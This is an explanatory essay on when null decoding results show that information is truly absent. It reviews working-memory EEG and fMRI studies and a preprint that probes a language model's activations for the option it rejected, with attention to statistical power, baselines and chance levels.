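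Christophel, Iamshchinina and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical specialization for attended versus unattended working memory*, looked for the activity directly. They criticised the earlier studies for testing few people, training classifiers on attended items in separate tasks, and analysing only some brain regions or electrodes. They scanned 87 people who were remembering the orientations of two striped patterns, and analysed brain activity during the delay before the first test.

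| Region | Attended item | Unattended item |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | p = 0.0006 | p = 0.42 |
| Intraparietal sulcus | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.0008 |
| Frontal eye fields | p = 0.007 | p = 0.0001 |

They point out that if they had examined only visual cortex, they might have concluded that unattended memories are silent.

The t-values for unattended items in the other two regions correspond to standardised effect sizes of about 0.35 and 0.41. If the true effect is 0.35, a study of 20 people has only about a 44% chance of a significant result. If 20 people averaged exactly 0.35, a Bayes factor comparing zero with effects of 0.5 or more would favour zero by about 2.5 to 1, according to the simplified calculation from brain decoding. Estimates selected for being significant tend to be too high, so the true power of small studies may have been even lower.

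The null result for unattended items in visual cortex is not strong evidence of absence either. By the same calculation, it rules out only standardised effects above about 0.2. The effect for attended items there was 0.36, so an unattended signal half as strong could have gone undetected. Christophel and colleagues say that more sensitive methods might find one.

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalyzed the EEG recordings of Wolff and colleagues. They ran the same decoding code on alpha power (the strength of oscillations at 8 to 12 cycles per second) instead of raw voltage, and could decode the unattended item throughout the delay.

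The voltage gave weaker evidence. Barbosa and colleagues smoothed it, averaged the decoding over the 200 milliseconds before the flash and pooled all trials, which gave p = 0.06 for the unattended item. They then kept only the sessions with the best decoding early in the delay, using one half of the trials to choose the sessions and the other half to test them. In those sessions they could decode the unattended item over the whole delay (p = 0.002). They attribute the original null result to low statistical power. They tried several analyses on one data set, so the p-values for voltage deserve some caution, and the result for alpha power is more convincing.

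Alpha power may follow where people direct their attention in space, and participants could have remembered an orientation as a location. That would affect theories of what the brain stores, but it doesn't support the claim that alpha power contains no information about orientation, because the orientation could still be decoded from it.

Barbosa and colleagues also suggest that an existing signal became easier to decode after the flash because the voltage varied less from trial to trial. Data processing may also explain part of the rise in decoding. EEG researchers often subtract the voltage at a reference time from the rest of each trial to remove slow drift. These data had a second subtraction during the delay, which can also remove a steady memory signal. When Barbosa and colleagues reversed the second subtraction, the rise was no longer visible.

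The dispute continues, but it is narrower. Christophel and colleagues reject the idea that unattended items are stored only silently, but accept that changes in synapses may contribute. Magnetic pulses to the brain can also make items decodable again, but Barbosa and colleagues leave open whether they do so by reviving silent traces. The pulses increase the variation between trials, as a model of silent storage predicts, but inconsistent placement of the coil could have the same effect.

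Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020), who defend a separate latent state, argue in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* that active and latent memories differ in what they do, not in how strongly the brain encodes them. On this view latent items could have their own code or brain areas, and the findings of Christophel and colleagues fit the theory. This is a considerable retreat from the claim that latent items leave no trace in ongoing activity. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) likewise calls the items "activity-silent, or at least activity-quiescent". A failure to decode would be even weaker evidence for quiet activity than for silence, since quiet activity still carries a signal.

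### The path a language model did not choose

In the preprint *Before the Choice* (November 2026), Sion asked whether a language model's activations contain information about the option it is about to reject. Each prompt described a made-up map of labelled states with two opening moves, A and B, and rewards at the ends of the paths. Gemma-4-31B-it had to answer A or B. Sion recorded its activations at the last token before the answer and trained a probe to pick, from six labels, the second state on the path the model did not choose. The probe matched the activation vector against each label's input embedding.

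Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and evaluated the probe on the test set once. The prompts came in pairs with different unchosen paths, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both prompts. The probe succeeded on about six of 293 pairs (0.020). A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on about 57 (0.195). The probe needed to beat four baselines but beat only one.

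Follow-up tests on the development data showed that the probe worked poorly. It could hardly identify the first state on the chosen path, although that label was printed in the prompt. Sion then replaced the label embeddings with the activations from the points where the model had read each label. The best version identified the unchosen state in both prompts of about 69% of pairs. The activations therefore did contain the information, though possibly at the labels' positions instead of the last token.

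This success didn't show whether the model represents the rejected path as such, which is what Sion wanted to know. Only two states lay at the second step, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the chosen state and pick the other. A decoder built to do this succeeded on 82% of pairs. This doesn't weaken a claim about information, because activations that reveal the chosen state also reveal the remaining one.

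In a redesigned task, the unchosen path had two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two prompts in each pair swapped these continuations. In the main condition, the swapped lines came after the labels, so the labels' activations were identical in both prompts. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both prompts, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%.

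Sion's first plan for scoring this task counted the pairs in which both answers were right and wrongly took chance to be 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). That figure is correct only if the two answers are independent. A decoder that has no information about which continuation leads to the reward, but always gives different answers to the two prompts, will get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In general, if a share d of pairs receives two different answers, an uninformed decoder gets both answers right on d/2 of all pairs.

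| Uninformed decoder | Accuracy per prompt | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| Answers independently | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always gives two different answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In simulations of the third kind of decoder, the original rule found a signal in 100% of data sets that contained none. The mistake can also hide a signal. If only 40% of pairs receive different answers, chance is 0.20, so a score of 0.25 is above chance even though it looks like guessing. Before recording the new activations, Sion switched to accuracy per prompt, compared it with 0.50, and tested the averages of whole families of related prompts. These changes reduced the false-positive rate in the simulations to about 2.5% or less, as intended.

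The first run of the new task was inconclusive because a positive control failed. The probe had to pick the first state on the chosen path out of 12 labels with at least 0.80 accuracy, but it reached only 0.399. With more training data and a better layer, it reached 0.886. It then identified the continuation of the chosen path with 0.756 accuracy and that of the unchosen path with 0.521 accuracy (p = 0.18, 141 families).

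Sion declines to call this evidence of absence because the result is exploratory and covers one model and one type of probe. The probe passed the positive controls but might still miss some forms of the information. Sion also decided against a final confirmatory test because, if the true accuracy were about 0.52, even a test on 600 new families would detect the effect only about 35% of the time.

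The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a three-point margin. The positive control for the chosen path is also less closely matched than it appears, because it included prompts in which the labels' own activations could help the probe. Sion found only 26 families in which they could not, and accuracy on those was 0.712 (interval 0.596 to 0.827). When the swapped lines came before the labels, the probe identified the unchosen continuation with 0.703 accuracy, so the activations did contain usable information about it in that arrangement.

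The prompt determines the right continuation, so the injectivity argument already made zero mutual information implausible. It is still uncertain whether a probe of this kind can decode the answer from the last vector.

### How often absence claims fail

These cases aren't a random sample of absence claims, so they can't show what share of such claims is wrong. Researchers who overturn a null result have something new to publish, while those who replicate it may not. Suppose researchers recheck 100 absence claims and publish only the reversals. Whether 5 or 50 of the claims were wrong, every published recheck will have overturned the original claim.

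These cases show that claims that information is absent can fail for different reasons, so guarding against one error does not protect against the others. More data would have helped with the EEG voltage, but no amount of data would have let a single linear probe read the colour of Othello discs from a code for "mine" and "yours". A nonlinear probe could read the colour, but it would not have found the unattended memories in a brain region that nobody had analysed. Sion's first probe needed better representations of the labels.

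The claims that later work overturned were also narrower than "no information". One was about linear decoders, and another was about ongoing brain activity in people who could demonstrably remember the item. Other null results from the same studies still stand. Barbosa and colleagues could not decode the items that participants were free to forget, even from alpha power or in the best sessions. They tested 30 people for one session each, and acknowledge that low statistical power is hard to rule out for this result too.

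To estimate how often published absence claims fail, researchers would need to retest a random sample of them under a fixed plan, using stronger probes, more data and planted signals. If 10 of 50 claims failed, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would be about 10% to 34%. This estimate would be a minimum, because a different decoder could still overturn claims that survived the retest.
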